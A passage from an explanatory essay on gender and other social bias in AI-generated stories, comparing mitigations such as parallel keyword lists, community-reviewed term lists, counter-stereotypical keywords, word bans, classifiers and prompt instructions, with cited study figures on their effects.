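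Neutral wording does not always remove the bias. Strengers and colleagues cite a study of a program that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. The program was still biased by gender after researchers deleted pronouns and first names from the text. Models can also add gender to neutral texts. In ProText, they added "he" more often than "she".

Avoiding gender doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shortage of female characters in Finkley and colleagues' animal stories, although they partly blame it. OLMo 3, the most neutral of the six models, avoided gender in 85% of its animal stories, yet about 22% of its gendered characters were female, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and only about 3% of its gendered characters were female.

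One recommendation is that developers aim for a more equal spread of genders. Someone with a keyword list could pick "wife" or "husband" at random before each story, which keeps the characters' gender visible without favouring either.

### Parallel lists

Picking at random works best with parallel lists, which differ only in their words for gender. These lists should barely reduce control over the topic, because the shared words still describe a marriage. They do make the stories less realistic if the user wants them to reflect how couples divide the housework on average.

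Stories can still differ when their keyword lists match. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Each prompt also named one of 35 countries and one of 12 storytellers, such as a grandmother or an uncle. A program counted how often words from published lists appeared in the almost 63,000 usable stories.

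| Kind of word | Stories for sons, compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| assertiveness | 18.9% more |
| ability | 13.0% more |
| agency | 8.5% more |
| family | 3.7% fewer |
| communion (warmth and ties to others) | 6.7% fewer |
| sociability | 14.4% fewer |

The balance between agency and communion shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though the shift was small and uncertain in one of them. Most of these differences are modest. More than 98% of the stories for either child contained both agency and communion words, and the counts covered every character, not just the hero. But changing a single word in the prompt was enough to produce these differences. A "wife" list and a "husband" list also differ by a word or two, so a similar gap could remain even after an author has matched everything else.

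An author could try to make the stories more equal by adding a few words about assertiveness to the "wife" list only. The lists would then be unequal, and the right number of words to add would probably vary between models.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also found that they could easily tell from a small Llama model's activations whether a story was for a daughter or a son. But when they swapped the activations between the two kinds of prompt, the agency and communion words changed no more reliably than after random changes of the same size. They made the swap only at the last token of the prompt and in three layers, so other interventions might work. Still, the result suggests that finding gender in a model's activations may not be enough to remove a stereotype, because the place where gender is easy to read may not be where it affects the story.

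### Asking people in the role

Wives who review a keyword list for "wife" may notice problems that other people miss. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I’m sorry to hear that*, used this kind of review for HolisticBias, a seed list of nearly 600 terms that describe people. They began with their own ideas and added related words from embeddings and WordNet. More than two dozen people then suggested changes, including specialists in the language of disability and members of Black, Latino, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities.

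The terms helped reveal biases that a search for insults would miss. For example, when a speaker said "I'm an autistic dad", the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 replied "I'm sorry to hear that." An autistic father could easily explain what is wrong with this pity, even though it isn't offensive in the usual sense.

Review takes time and may not produce agreement. Smith and colleagues marked some terms as disliked by people in the group described, but they call these judgements contentious and warn against treating them as authoritative. They keep the list open to corrections, partly because the words people use for themselves change. For "wife", useful reviewers would include women married to women, who would probably object to "husband", and women from traditions in which "dutiful" is a compliment. The list's author would still have to decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. Smith and colleagues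 didn't compare their list before and after the review, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They tested a remedy for the biased replies. They labelled replies by how strongly their style depended on the kind of person mentioned, then trained BlenderBot to write replies with the less biased label. Differences in style fell by 24% overall, and differences in sympathy fell by more than half, but differences in envy and hate grew. The chatbot also repeated the user's words more often, and its replies became slightly more offensive.

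### Words that contradict the stereotype

An author can also deliberately put "breadwinner" or "engineer" on the "wife" list. Strengers and colleagues call this steering and see it as a way to raise the standing of a disadvantaged group, whereas neutral wording only avoids the subject. There is some evidence that it would have an effect. In the children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues studied, a masculine trait in the prompt largely cancelled out the effect of a feminine one on the characters' gender.

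The danger is overcorrecting, as in the film scripts. If every wife is an engineer who supports her family, the stories are as narrow as before, and a reader may notice the pattern. Adding women or giving them better jobs also doesn't necessarily change how the text describes them. Finkley and colleagues cite a finding by Mickel and colleagues that models described women and men differently even when women appeared more often.

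Varying the keywords might avoid this better than reversing the stereotype. An author could write down ten activities, including cooking, welding and reading, and have a program draw two of them for each story about a wife or a husband. Each activity would be on the keyword list for about a fifth of the stories. This keeps cooking possible without making it typical, although the model could still add more of it by itself. The author would have less control over any single story, since some draws will suit the plot badly.

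Strengers and colleagues also suggest playing with gender, such as by having a chatbot answer questions about its sex by joking that it is software. They admit this is the hardest approach to automate, because the randomness that makes text surprising can also make it nonsensical.

### What banned words take with them

To avoid the stereotype of wives in kitchens, someone might ban the words "cooking" and "kitchen" from a model's output. The best evidence on word bans comes from training data, where developers use lists of forbidden words to remove whole pages. That evidence only partly applies to bans on output, but it shows that a list can remove much more than its intended target.

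In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only about 31% belonged to groups with mainly sexual content. Other pages dealt with medicine, science or law.

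The list also removed some people's writing much more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page.

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| other English | 7.2% |

These figures estimate the dialect of the pages, not who wrote them, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. A model trained on C4 therefore had fewer chances to learn that a woman can have a wife.

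*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 that named real people. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Among sentences that named people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3% of those that named women and 1.6% of those that named men.

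Bans on output have similar side effects. Strengers and colleagues note that blocking a slur for Pakistanis can also block "Pakistan", which begins with the same letters. Banning "cooking" would rule out a story about a wife who runs a restaurant, but the model could still write about a wife who makes dinner every night. Paech and colleagues' program can instead lower the word's probability, which would leave the restaurant story possible.

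### A classifier or an instruction instead of a list

A trained classifier can judge a whole sentence, so it could in principle distinguish a wife who runs a restaurant from one who is expected to cook. But it isn't necessarily fairer than a word list. One of the toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 0.9% of the sentences about Western women and 0.3% of those about Western men. It removed far less than the word list did, but the ratio between women and men was more unequal. Two filters for text quality removed a larger share of the sentences about men. One of them removed 44.6% of the sentences about Western men and 33.1% of those about Western women.

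Classifiers are also harder to correct than word lists. Smith and colleagues point out that someone using a word list can trace a failure to a particular term. If "mom" on a housework list causes problems, anyone can delete it, whereas fixing a classifier usually means finding new examples and retraining it.

The easiest alternative is to tell the model what to avoid: "Write about a wife, and don't assume that she does the housework." The resulting text should read more naturally than text produced with a strong logit bonus, and an instruction can express exceptions that a list can't. But its strength can't be set precisely, and it may not be enough to prevent stereotypes. The workers who wrote new personas for LIGHT were instructed to avoid stereotypes and still invented mostly men, though models may respond differently from people.

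There is less evidence on how to reduce bias in models from 2025 and 2026 than on the bias itself. Apsel and Jones found that switching on reasoning removed most of the measured bias in Claude Opus 4.1's word associations, but they didn't test stories. Finkley and colleagues cite an attempt by Dimgba and colleagues (2025) to reduce gender and ethnic bias in stories using models' own explanations. The large studies of animal stories and bedtime stories measured how recent models write by default, but didn't test whether an instruction would change it, which they could have done simply by adding one sentence to half of the prompts.
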